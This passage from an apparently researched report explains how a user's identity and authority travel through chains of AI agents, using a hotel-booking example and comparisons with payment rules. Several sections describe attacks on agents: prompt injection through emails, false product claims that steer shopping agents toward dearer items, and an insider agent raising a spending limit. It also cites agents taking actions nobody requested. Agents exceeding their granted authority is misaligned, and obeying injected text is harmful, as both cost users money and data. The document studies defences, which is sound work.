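The OpenID Foundation paper argues for naming both the user and the agent. South writes that, at present, services often log an agent's actions exactly as they log the user's own. Separate identifiers would let the hotel block a faulty agent without locking Ana out, and let an investigator see which of them acted. The standards for this are still at an early stage. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) drafted a general approach to identifying agents and giving them permissions, and an IETF working group had adopted it by September 2026 as the basis for further work.

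Loosemore also wants evidence about both the operator and the person, but different evidence about each. A public service or business would first check the operator's signature, then check that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and finally apply its own limits. The permission need not reveal more about the person than the service needs. Flanagan similarly holds that proving an agent has authority does not necessarily require knowing who gave it.

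That seems the best starting point for most tasks, because a service does not need a name for every use of originator data. The hotel can enforce Ana's EUR 200 limit if it can verify the limit, whoever set it. It can collect a no-show fee from an operator that has agreed to pay. To recognise a barred guest, it needs an identifier that stays the same between bookings, but this need not be a legal name. Screening against a sanctions list does require the name. Requiring every agent to always name its user would therefore expose much personal information to services that do not need it.

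When the originator is an organisation, naming it raises fewer privacy concerns, and the Legal Entity Identifier that the payment rules already recognise could work for agents too. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes building on a digital version of the identifier that software can verify. GLEIF, the foundation that manages the identifier system, has an interest in new uses for it. A company would issue its agent a mandate credential showing which organisation the agent acts for and what it may do. The lamp supplier in Priya's case could then check both the furniture maker's identity and the agent's authority, without necessarily learning anything about Priya.

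GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, often for short periods and on many small subtasks, so companies will have to issue and cancel these credentials frequently, sometimes in the middle of a task. A sub-agent's mandate may be needed for only a few minutes, while a company's identifier can stay the same for years. GLEIF warns that systems in which an outside body must approve every new credential may be too slow.

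## How originator identity is passed from agent to agent

The hotel can recognize Ana as the originator only if her identity reaches it through three agents. Engineers have developed two main ways to carry it. In token exchange, a server issues a new token at each hop, identifying both Ana and the agents that have handled her task. In a signed chain, a record travels with the task and gains a signed entry at each hop.

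### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can make a booking with a token that identifies only Ana. The token may be her own or a new one that a server issued in her name. Security engineers call this impersonation, even when she has agreed to it. The hotel learns that the booking originated with Ana, but its logs don't show that an agent made it.

A credential that identifies only the booking sub-agent has the opposite defect, because it leaves Ana out. In delegation, the token identifies both Ana and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, supports both delegation and impersonation. With impersonation, the service cannot distinguish the agent from Ana, within the rights that the token grants. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as Ana's representative. The IETF published the document in 2020 as RFC 8693, part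 of OAuth, the family of standards behind the access tokens that MCP uses.

### Token exchange, hop by hop

An agent that wants to call another service trades the token it holds for a new one. For delegation, the exchange works like this:

1. The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token represents the person it is acting for, and the actor token represents the agent itself.
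2. It specifies which service it wants to call and which permissions it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens. The subject token may have a "may_act" field that lists who can act for the person, and the server can use it to turn away anyone else.
4. The server issues a new token for that one service. The examples in the RFC last between a minute and an hour.
5. The agent presents the new token to the service.

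If the agent sends only a subject token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it also sends an actor token, whoever runs the server decides whether the new token identifies both parties.

This example assumes that all the companies involved in Ana's booking use a single authorisation server, which is unrealistic but keeps the example short. Ana logs in and approves the task, and the server gives her assistant a subject token. The RFC has no field for a price limit, so the example puts the limit in "scope", a list of permissions whose meaning each service defines. The tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed data. The example omits each token's issuer and expiry time.

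The assistant makes the first exchange and sends this token to the travel agent program:

```json
{
  "aud": "travel-agent.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "search_hotels book_room max_eur_200",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" }
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field identifies the service that may accept the token. The outer "sub" (subject) field identifies Ana, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent acting for her.

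The travel agent program now uses that token as the subject token in an exchange of its own. It sends the result to the booking sub-agent:

```json
{
  "aud": "booking-agent.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "book_room max_eur_200",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-agent.example",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" }
  }
}
```

The permission to search is gone because the sub-agent only reserves rooms. Engineers call this narrowing of authority "attenuation". RFC 8693 allows it but leaves the decision to the server's operator.

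After a third exchange, the sub-agent sends this token to the hotel:

```json
{
  "aud": "hotel.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "book_room max_eur_200",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-agent.example",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" }
    }
  }
}
```

The current agent is in the outermost "act" field, and the earliest agent is the most deeply nested. With impersonation, the token would look the same but have no "act" field.

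The hotel can now refuse the EUR 260 room if its software can interpret the "max_eur_200" entry. It can also refuse Ana if it has barred her, or refuse the booking sub-agent. But it must not refuse the booking because of the travel agent program or the assistant, which are earlier actors. Under the RFC, a service deciding on access must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The hotel can log them and review them if something goes wrong.

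This rule stops the hotel from giving the sub-agent extra rights just because a trusted company appears earlier in the chain. It also means that if the hotel has stopped dealing with the travel agent program after a series of frauds, the program can still reach the hotel through a sub-agent with a clean record.

### Where token exchange works

Token exchange already works inside a single company. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes how a whole workforce uses dozens of internal MCP servers through one gateway, which checks who is making each call. The company adopted token exchange because its logs had to show both the employee and the agent, and an ordinary OAuth token can identify only one of them. During a security review, a single query showed what every agent had done for every user in the previous month.

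The most common mistake they report is checking the token for the wrong recipient. In Ana's case, when the travel agent program presents its token for exchange, the server has to check that the token was addressed to that program. A badly configured server instead checks that it was addressed to the service the program wants to call next.

The final service in this company does not always receive the employee's identity, because some systems accept only a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. In that case, the gateway checks that the employee may use the account, logs both identities and makes the call with the account's credential.

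Token exchange is harder between companies because each normally has its own authorisation server, and the hotel's server has no basis for accepting a token from an unknown one. The IETF's OAuth working group is developing a method called identity chaining, which *OAuth Delegation Chain* (Liu, 2026) describes as a way to carry identity across such boundaries. The booking sub-agent would first get a token from its own authorisation server, addressed to the hotel's server. It would then exchange this at the hotel's server for a local token for the reservation service. This works only if the hotel's server already trusts the other server, so the two companies need an arrangement before the first booking.

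Cancellation is another weak point. If Ana changes her mind, the server can refuse further exchanges, but cancelling her original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that came from it. RFC 8693 leaves each deployment to decide whether it should.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

In token exchange, the hotel relies on a server for the whole history of the task. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes that the agents sign the history themselves. Under this scheme, the Agent Identity Protocol, a token consists of blocks, and each agent that delegates the task adds a block signed with its own key. Ana's token could grow like this:

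| Block | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A system acting for Ana | Search for and book a hotel; spend up to 200; at most three delegations; valid for 30 minutes |
| 1 | Assistant | The travel agent program may search and book, up to 200; purpose: "hotel for one night" |
| 2 | Travel agent program | The booking sub-agent may book, up to 200; purpose: "reserve the chosen room" |
| 3 (optional) | Booking sub-agent | Room booked for 185 |

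An agent can narrow the authority it passes on without contacting any server, but it cannot widen that authority. If the travel agent program wrote 260 in block 2, the hotel's software would reject the token, because block 1 allows only 200.

However, the budget is only a limit written into the token, and the software that checks the token does not add up what the agents spend. The hotel would still have to compare the room's price with the limit, and two separate bookings at 185 would both pass.

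The hotel also needs to know whose key signed block 0. The protocol offers two kinds of identity: one tied to a web domain, where the hotel can download the public key, and one that is only a public key, which suits a sub-agent that exists for a few minutes. Ana probably has no domain, so the company behind her assistant would have to sign for her, and the hotel would depend on that company to identify her correctly. A bare key would let the hotel check that the same party signed two requests, but not find out who that party was.

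Each delegation block adds 340 to 380 bytes. Going by Prakash's measurements, a token with two delegations, like Ana's before the final report, would be about 1.2 or 1.3 kilobytes. Checking it takes less than a millisecond. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total time. Almost all the rest was spent waiting for the model.

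Prakash also tested the protocol against 600 attacks, 100 in each of six categories:

- using a tool that the delegation did not cover
- delegating further than the token allowed
- reusing an expired token
- presenting a token signed with the wrong key
- leaving the purpose of a delegation blank
- altering a character in the token

The Agent Identity Protocol stopped all 600 attempts, and a system with no signatures stopped none. Plain signed JWTs stopped 400, but missed every attempt to delegate too far or to leave the purpose blank.

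These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The two categories that JWTs missed break rules that the new protocol introduces, and a plain JWT has no field for either. An agent could satisfy the rule about purposes by writing "task". Repeating a fixed check 100 times also adds little, because the software should produce the same result each time. The test shows that the software enforces its own rules, but it did not cover an agent that stays within its permissions and lies, which Prakash treats as outside the protocol's scope.

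The tests ran on one machine, and Prakash leaves a comparison with a real OAuth system for later work. That comparison matters because the paper's case against OAuth is partly wrong. Token exchange can record the original chain in nested "act" fields, although Prakash writes that it keeps no such record.

### Human Delegation Provenance

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a related protocol that focuses on recording what a person approved. Its token starts with a signed statement of who gave the instruction and what it covered. In Ana's case, the statement might read "Book one hotel room for at most EUR 200". Each agent then adds an entry that includes a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on each entry also covers all the earlier ones, so changing an early entry invalidates the later signatures.

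The hotel would run seven checks:

1. The software recognises the protocol version.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The signature on the original statement is valid.
4. The entries are numbered without gaps.
5. The signature on every entry is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the person allowed.
7. The token belongs to the current session.

The hotel can do all these checks offline if it has the issuer's public key and the session identifier. But none of them would stop the booking of the EUR 260 room, because the price limit is written as an ordinary sentence and the protocol relies on other software to compare an agent's actions with that limit.

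Dalugoda's later IETF draft, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), is clearer about two limits of the current version. All the agents are supposed to belong to the same trusted group of systems, and the issuer, rather than the agents, signs every entry with one key. A valid signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the travel agent program's step, not that the program took it. An agent also needs the issuer's help to add an entry, although anyone with the key can check the finished record offline. Dalugoda plans to let agents sign for themselves in a future version.

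The draft also states that someone can delete entries from the end of the chain and leave a shorter record that passes all seven checks. This corrects the original paper, which states that removing any entry would make the checks fail. Dalugoda suggests that the parties agree separately on how many entries to expect.

### Comparing the methods

| | Token exchange | Agent Identity Protocol | Human Delegation Provenance |
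|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the hotel must trust | The authorisation server, which writes the whole token | Whoever signs block 0 for Ana, and each agent for its own block | The issuer, which signs every entry |
| Use between companies | Possible if their servers already trust each other | Possible without a shared server, if the hotel can identify and trust the keys | The current version assumes one trusted group |
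| Cancellation | The server can refuse further exchanges; existing tokens may stay valid until they expire | Mainly through expiry, preferably within an hour | Through expiry, after 24 hours by default, or the end of the session |
| Offline use | The hotel can check a signed token offline, but each exchange needs the server | Agents can extend and check a token offline once they have the keys | The hotel can check offline, but adding an entry needs the issuer |
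| Size | Each hop adds one agent's identifier | Each hop adds 340 to 380 bytes | About 4 to 8 kilobytes for ten hops |

Token size is unlikely to be the deciding factor, because even the largest of these tokens is much smaller than an ordinary web page. Both signed-chain protocols also let an agent send a short reference instead when a token is too long for a request header.

The harder choice is between working offline and being able to cancel. If agents don't have to contact a server, they won't learn that Ana has changed her mind. Dalugoda describes a rival design, the Intent Provenance Protocol, in which agents check a central register of cancelled tokens before every action. Cancellation is then quick, but agents cannot safely act when the register is unreachable. A short expiry time is probably good enough for a booking that takes two minutes, but it may not be for a company whose agents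 can move large sums.

If Ana gives an instruction in March for a room in September, a short-lived token can expire before the agents finish the task. RFC 8693 lets the server issue a refresh token, which an agent can use to get new access tokens when the user is absent. Human Delegation Provenance instead has the issuer create a new token that links back to the old one, so an investigator can see how the permission changed.

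The same kind of link helps when two people share a task. An RFC 8693 token has only one subject, so if Ana rents a holiday flat with a friend, the token has no obvious place for the friend. Under Dalugoda's protocol, each of them can issue a token, and the second token refers to the first. The landlord's software then checks both.

### A delegation chain for OpenID Connect

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) also keeps the central server but gives the receiving service much more information to check. It proposes an extension to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The extension includes a "delegation_chain" field that lists every delegation in order, starting with the user. Each entry records who delegated, to whom, when, with which permissions, and which server or other party confirmed it.

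For Ana, the entries would run from Ana to the assistant, from the assistant to the travel agent program, and from that program to the booking sub-agent. The hotel would have to check that the times are in order, that it trusts whoever confirmed each step, and that the recipient in each entry is the delegator in the next. It would also check that no step expands the permissions, that the request respects any constraints, and that any signatures on individual steps are valid. It would then apply its own policies, such as a maximum number of steps.

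The rule in the OpenID Connect proposal is close to the opposite of the one in RFC 8693. Under the proposal, a hotel that had barred the travel agent program could refuse the booking because that program appears in the middle of the chain. The proposal is more useful than RFC 8693 for a service that wants to know who has handled a request.

The proposal's minimum requirements are weak, though. Signatures on individual steps are optional, so the hotel may still depend on the server that issued the token. The whole "delegation_chain" field is optional too, and a token is only required to identify the most recent delegator, which here is the travel agent program, not Ana. Despite its official-sounding name, the proposal is the work of one author, not an OpenID Foundation standard.

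### IETF work after the November 2026 meeting

RFC 8693 is a finished IETF standard, but much of the IETF's newer work on delegation is at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates it. A draft carries more weight once a working group adopts it, meaning the group has agreed to develop it, but it may still change a good deal before publication.

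Working groups have adopted at least three relevant drafts. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists two from the OAuth group. One describes the identity chaining method, which carries identity between companies. The other, Transaction Tokens, preserves the user's identity as a request passes between services inside one trusted domain. Transaction Tokens could help within the travel agent's own systems but would not get Ana's identity to the hotel.

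The third is the general approach to agent identity by Kasselman and colleagues, which now belongs to the working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). A workload is a running piece of software, and the group treats agents as workloads. The draft explains how to apply existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol.

Several other drafts would fill gaps in RFC 8693, but they were individual submissions when their authors published them in 2026:

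- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the RFC has no common rules for preserving or checking a chain over several exchanges. They offer six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain a service gets to see.
- Liu's draft adds a list of delegation records next to the "act" field. The authorisation server vouches for each record, and the party that delegated can add its own signature, which brings token exchange closer to a signed chain.
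- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would make the "act" field work in the same way across different kinds of token and label what kind of party each actor is.
- Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, would add the acting agent to Transaction Tokens and keep the person or organisation behind it in the "sub" field.

Dalugoda's protocol is an individual submission too.

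The number of proposals has become a problem. At an OAuth group meeting in June, a participant reported that people had submitted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. According to the IETF's minutes (2026), there was "too much for one person to read", and the participant had asked Claude to find and sort the drafts. The group was still discussing how to choose among them.

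People at the IETF also disagree about the scope of its work on agents. At the July meeting in Vienna, participants voted 154 to 51 in favour of creating a working group on agent communication, but 124 to 38 against the scope its supporters had proposed, Forkast reported.

Auditing has made slower progress. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls for records that connect what a user intended with each delegation, each permission and the final action. The draft is an individual submission. In July, the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, but one took place at the November meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan. It was a "birds of a feather" session, where IETF participants explore whether a topic needs a working group.

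## When identity passed down a chain can be trusted

Every signature on Ana's booking can be valid, and the hotel can still reserve a room that she never wanted. The methods for carrying her identity answer only some of the hotel's questions. It helps to separate four properties of the data that the hotel receives:

- Integrity: nobody has changed the data since somebody wrote it.
- Source: the data comes from the party that it names as the sender.
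- Truth: the data was correct when that party first entered it.
- Authorisation: the originator approved this particular act.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails. Suppose the hotel receives a record that reads "From Ana's assistant: one room for Ana, at most EUR 200". A stranger could write that record and send it over an encrypted connection. It would have integrity because nobody changed it on the way, but the assistant never sent it. In another case, the assistant's operator signed and sent the record, so the source is right, but the name is false because the person who opened the account was pretending to be Ana. In a third, Ana opened the account and set the limit, so the record is true, but she asked for a room in Porto and never authorised this request for one in Lisbon.

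A digital signature lets a recipient check who signed a message and whether it has been altered, but the accuracy of the identity in it depends on whoever checked Ana's identity. Similarly, payment rules make the ordering bank responsible for the accuracy of the originator's details and intermediaries responsible for passing them on unaltered, though some banks have altered messages.

Authorisation is the easiest thing to lose as a request passes down the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a call as "semantically detached from the original authorization" when earlier agents have summarised the user's task and passed on only part of it. The tool may still be able to identify exactly which program is calling.

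### A limit that rose from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested how much the last agent in a chain can verify. They built a four-party health insurance workflow on A2A, using fictional patient data. A reimbursement client starts the request. A Patient Agent writes the authorisation, which states the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. A Hospital Agent validates the claim and forwards it to an Insurance Agent, which makes the decision. The path never changed, and all four parties knew it in advance.

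They ran the workflow in four configurations, each of which added one layer of protection to the one before:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median security processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; this is the basic workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed statement about the agent that is calling | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorisation, which travels along the whole chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
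| C3 | A new signature on each request from one agent to the next | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The times don't include network or storage delays, so a real system would be slower. But five milliseconds is very little compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its language model.

The evidence in C2 includes a hash of the authorisation, which is a short value that is computed from the authorisation and changes if the authorisation does. It also includes a list of the agents in the chain, an expiry time and a single-use number. The Insurance Agent recomputes the hash from the authorisation it received and compares it with the hash in the evidence.

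Donno and colleagues then tried 15 attacks:

- One impersonated the sender.
- Three changed the request text, the statement about the caller or the authorisation evidence.
- Five each changed one field of the authorisation, such as the amount or the beneficiary.
- Two put an unexpected agent in the chain or changed its destination.
- One added a permission.
- Three reused an old request, reused old evidence or presented expired evidence.

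The prototype rejected 14 of them. It accepted the added permission, which would have let the Hospital Agent approve reimbursements. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it didn't compare the permissions at one hop with those at the next. Donno and colleagues ran this attack against the path check alone, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have got the change through the whole system.

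The more worrying result came from a separate test, in which the attacker was one of the trusted parties. The Hospital Agent took an authorisation for at most EUR 120 and did the following:

1. It changed the limit to EUR 9,000.
2. It recomputed the hash to match.
3. It added its own legitimate entry to the list of agents and recomputed the code that protects the evidence.
4. It signed a new request with its own genuine key.

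The request passed every check, so the Insurance Agent could be sure that the Hospital Agent had sent it and that nobody had altered it since. But the Insurance Agent could not tell that the Patient Agent had allowed only EUR 120.

### Shared keys and the originator's signature

The fraud worked because the prototype protected the evidence with an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. Unlike a digital signature, an HMAC is created and checked with the same key, so any party that can check the code can also produce a valid one for different data. The Hospital Agent had the key because it needed to add its entry to the evidence. A valid code therefore showed only that a party with the key had written the evidence.

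Suppose instead that the Patient Agent had signed the limit with its own private key. The Hospital Agent could still check and forward the EUR 120 authorisation, but it could not produce the Patient Agent's signature for EUR 9,000. The Insurance Agent would catch the change as long as it knew the Patient Agent's public key and required that signature. Donno and colleagues suggest this approach. As alternatives, they suggest that each agent could sign its own delegation, or that the agents could use tokens whose permissions a holder can only narrow. All three take more work to manage keys, credentials or policies.

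The signature would also have to cover the details of what the user agreed to. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that pay with stablecoins, which are crypto-assets tied to a currency such as the dollar. In a common type of payment, the user's wallet signs the payer, recipient, amount and time window, but not the order. On local copies of the deployed code, attempts to pass off a payment for one order as payment for another at the same price succeeded in all 300 trials. They failed in all 300 when the wallet included a hash of the order's terms in the signed data. Similarly, Ana's signature on "EUR 185 to this hotel" would not show which of two EUR 185 rooms she had agreed to.

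A signature also would not make the original entry true. In the reimbursement workflow, the client starts the request, but the Patient Agent writes the authorisation. The agent's signature would preserve whatever it wrote, including any mistake.

### What attenuation adds

Attenuation, the rule that no agent passes on more authority than it received, would have stopped the one attack that got past the path check. The verifier compares each set of permissions with the previous set and rejects anything new. To stop the change from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, though, the verifier would also need a trustworthy record of the original amount, so attenuation and the originator's signature work best together.

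Several recent designs combine them. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that delegates signs its hop, and the software treats a request for wider authority as malformed and checks for cancellation at every hop. *PCM* (2026) requires a named person to approve the exact terms of the first grant, and later grants can only narrow them. Surapani and colleagues caution that this agreement is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

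Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, works the idea out in more detail. A gateway outside the language model holds each agent's permissions, and every action has to go through it. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not make (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

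(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it must follow every prohibition in either. If Ana's travel agent program may search and book, and the sub-agent's role allows it to book and cancel, the sub-agent may only book.

The prohibited combinations deal with a problem that narrowing alone would miss. An agent may need both to read confidential files and to send email, but together these permissions let it leak the files. The gateway records what the agents do in the session and blocks the action that would complete a prohibited combination.

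Before each action, the gateway confirms the agent's identity, the scope and the link to this task. It also requires approval for high-impact actions, makes sure it can log the action, and compares the action with the purpose the user declared at the start.

In 99 invented delegation chains of two to eight hops, the gateway always gave the expected answer. Muruaga also simulated an agent that had fallen under an attacker's control, by inserting the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. The last row of this table comes from a different public benchmark, which tested the gateway's rules without running a live agent:

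| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Doing harm with a single permitted action | 100% | 60.4% |

The protection lowered agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. It also depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. In one benchmark, removing a single pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

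The 60.4% matters most for Ana. Muruaga's design limits which authority an agent can use and in what combinations, but it doesn't check whether a permitted action is the right one. It doesn't generally check details such as price either, so the hotel would need something else to stop the EUR 260 room booking.

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, tries to go further and check whether each subtask still serves the user's original purpose. A central service issues every token and checks every delegation. It enforces six properties by fixed rules:

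- Authority can only narrow.
- Policies that apply at the start apply throughout.
- An investigator can reconstruct the chain.
- The service can limit the damage once it detects a violation.
- Agents make only permitted calls.
- Agents return only permitted kinds of output.

In one of Patil's examples, an agent that handles disability benefits delegates a records search to a second agent. The service blocks the second agent when it tries to send records outside, because that call is not on its list of permitted calls. When the second agent makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile, the service blocks the output.

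The seventh property is that the subtask preserves the user's intent, which the service checks with a keyword filter and a small language model. Across 516 scenarios, the full system stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 legitimate requests. But the rules on calls and outputs alone also stopped all 150 attacks. When Patil tested the intent check alone against carefully reworded malicious instructions, it caught only 13% of them.

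Patil argues that no fixed rule could do this job without errors unless people gave instructions in a formal language. An instruction such as "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean helping a community group or selling data to insurers, and software given only the words cannot distinguish the two. Patil acknowledges that this isn't a formal proof, but the example is convincing.

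### Agents misled by what they read

An agent chooses what to do before it signs anything. If text on a web page changes that choice, the agent signs the new choice with the same key, and the signature is just as valid.

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that it only has permission to read, and the sub-agent pays with a valid credential. Security engineers call a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party a confused deputy. Attenuation would stop this payment, because read-only permission does not include paying. It would not help if the user had asked the agent to pay invoices and the email contained a false one.

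Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested a subtler attack on Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed statements, called mandates, for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. They added a false claim, but no instruction, to a product listing, for example that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and the more expensive one was its successor. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. Across 17 Google models, the rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, while for Claude Opus 5 it was 1.2%. A better model can clearly help, but the receiving service can't tell from a valid signature how easily the agent is fooled.

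Louck and colleagues then checked 68 of the manipulated carts against the listings. Their software rejected none of them, since each cart contained a real product at its advertised price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) likewise says that mandates are strong evidence of the facts signed in them but don't show that the cart matched the person's request.

AP2's security document calls it "infeasible" to prevent prompt injection, in which text from outside manipulates a model, so the protocol tries to limit the damage instead. Louck and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a more expensive product than it needed to and the user has set no budget. That rule flagged all 68 carts, but also all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product without a budget. Because Ana has set a budget, the rule would not require her confirmation if a false claim moved her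 from a EUR 120 room to one at EUR 185.

A fuller record can at least help trace an attack afterwards. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user signs the task, each agent signs its step, and each step contains a hash of the one before. The signatures and hashes expose an agent that rewrites the task or tampers with earlier results. They don't expose an agent that returns a false result under its own name, so a language model reads the record to identify the culprit. The guilty agent was among those identified in 98% of cases overall, and in 83% of cases involving false intermediate results, the closest match to a travel agent program that misreports room prices. The language model was working on the assumption that an attack had taken place, so these figures don't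 show how often it would detect one in ordinary traffic.

### What small tests can show

One successful attack is enough to prove a weakness. The EUR 9,000 request shows that Donno and colleagues' shared-key design lets an insider raise a limit, even though the data was invented and the chain had only four parties. Rejected attacks are weaker evidence, for the same reasons as in Prakash's test of the Agent Identity Protocol. Donno and colleagues repeated five of their attacks 100 times each, and all 500 attempts were rejected, but they warn against treating this result as a detection rate for attacks in general.

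A perfect score also depends on who wrote the test. Patil designed both SentinelAgent and its 516 scenarios, and acknowledges designing the attacks so that one of the system's checks could catch them. Muruaga mostly used public benchmarks, which is better, but these are also synthetic.

The designs are also difficult to compare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never tested isolation and access-control defences against each other on a shared benchmark. The defences also assumed that whoever wrote the policy was honest. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless actions nobody had requested at rates of up to 17.1%, so an agent can depart from its instructions even without an attacker.

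The tests leave out much of what would make Ana's booking difficult in practice. Donno and colleagues, for example, did not study how companies would distribute and replace keys, or how agents would find partners they had never dealt with.

### The first agent and the ordering bank

All the later checks depend on what the first party wrote. In Grace's payment to Peru, that party is bank A, a supervised institution that must verify her details. Bank B examined bank A in advance.

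The company behind Ana's assistant has no such duty under Recommendation 16, and the hotel has probably never examined it.

The assistant also has more room for error than the bank. Grace tells bank A exactly how much to send and to whom. Ana writes a sentence, and her assistant has to turn it into permissions that software can check. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes a failure in which a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. A quote tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 without naming a seller, and a badly written rule lets the agent accept the higher price. The signed authority now allows $80, and a malicious merchant charges that amount. No later agent has widened the permissions, so the chain passes the attenuation check. In a related weakness, the screen could show the user one limit while the software signed a higher one.

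The proposed remedy is for the software to reject any maximum above the user's limit and to sign only what it displayed. PCM's rule that a person must approve the exact terms would also help, if that person reads them. But with both, the user still depends on the software that displays the terms. The design by You and colleagues has the same limit, because it is secure only if the wallet that shows and signs the terms is trustworthy.

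Bank B relies on bank A mainly to know who Grace is, while the hotel relies on the assistant's operator both to know who Ana is and to have understood her request.

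## Where originator data goes missing in payments

Bank A has a legal duty to send Grace's details with her payment, and a supervisor can punish it for leaving them out. The details can still fail to reach anyone who uses them. Perhaps no institution asked for them, a computer system dropped them on the way, or a bank employee deleted them to hide who was paying. The customer may also have given a false name, or the details may have arrived intact at a bank that never looked at them.

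These failures don't all look alike to the institution that receives the message:

| What happened | What arrives | Would a check for blank fields catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No institution collected the data | A message with gaps, or no message at all | Only if there is a message |
| A system lost the data in conversion | A blank field, or a name or address cut short | Yes for a blank, often not for a shortened entry |
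| Somebody removed the data | Often a message that looks normal | Only if the field is now empty |
| Somebody supplied false data | A complete message | No |
| Nobody read the data | A complete message | No |

Under the travel rule, intermediaries should look for missing data, so their checks are much better at catching accidental omissions than attempts to deceive the next bank.

### Data that nobody collected

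The rules allow some gaps because payments below the threshold need less data. *Recommendation 16*, an older text of the standard from CFATF (the FATF's sister body in the Caribbean), calls on countries to keep thresholds low because even small transfers can finance terrorism. It also calls on them to consider whether stricter rules would drive payments underground or shut people out of the financial system.

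Crypto-assets create a much larger gap. The holder of an unhosted wallet controls its crypto-assets without a crypto service provider and can send them directly to another unhosted wallet. The travel rule places duties on institutions, and no institution is involved in such a transfer, so nobody has to collect a name. A public blockchain records the transfer but identifies the wallets only by their addresses.

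According to FATF's July update on crypto-assets (FATF, 2026), criminals pass money through several such wallets to distance themselves from any wallet that the travel rule covers. When the money reaches a provider, that provider can identify its own customer and see the address that sent the last transfer, but it may not know who started the chain.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much money moves this way. FATF has tried to measure it, but the data from different companies disagreed too much. Only 31 of the 133 jurisdictions in its 2026 survey collect and assess figures on these transfers. Of the 66 that gave a risk rating, 58 called the transfers high-risk, so at least 27 jurisdictions did so without both collecting and assessing figures.

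### Data lost between systems

Grace's date of birth went missing from bank A's message because of a quirk in the format. Similar losses happen when a bank converts a message from one format to another.

For decades, banks sent international payments in an older format developed by Swift, the bank-owned cooperative that runs the main network for these messages. Its standard customer payment message allows 140 characters, in four lines of 35, for the originator's name and address together. ISO 20022 allows 140 characters for the name alone and has separate fields for the address. A system that converts an ISO 20022 message into the old format may therefore have to cut part of the name or address. The old format also has no dedicated field for the "ultimate debtor", the person on whose behalf somebody else is paying, so the system has to put that person's details in a free-text field or omit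 them.

Swift ended general use of the old format for cross-border payment instructions in November 2025. That removes one common cause of lost data, but a payment can still pass through a domestic system or a bank's internal software that can hold less data than the original message.

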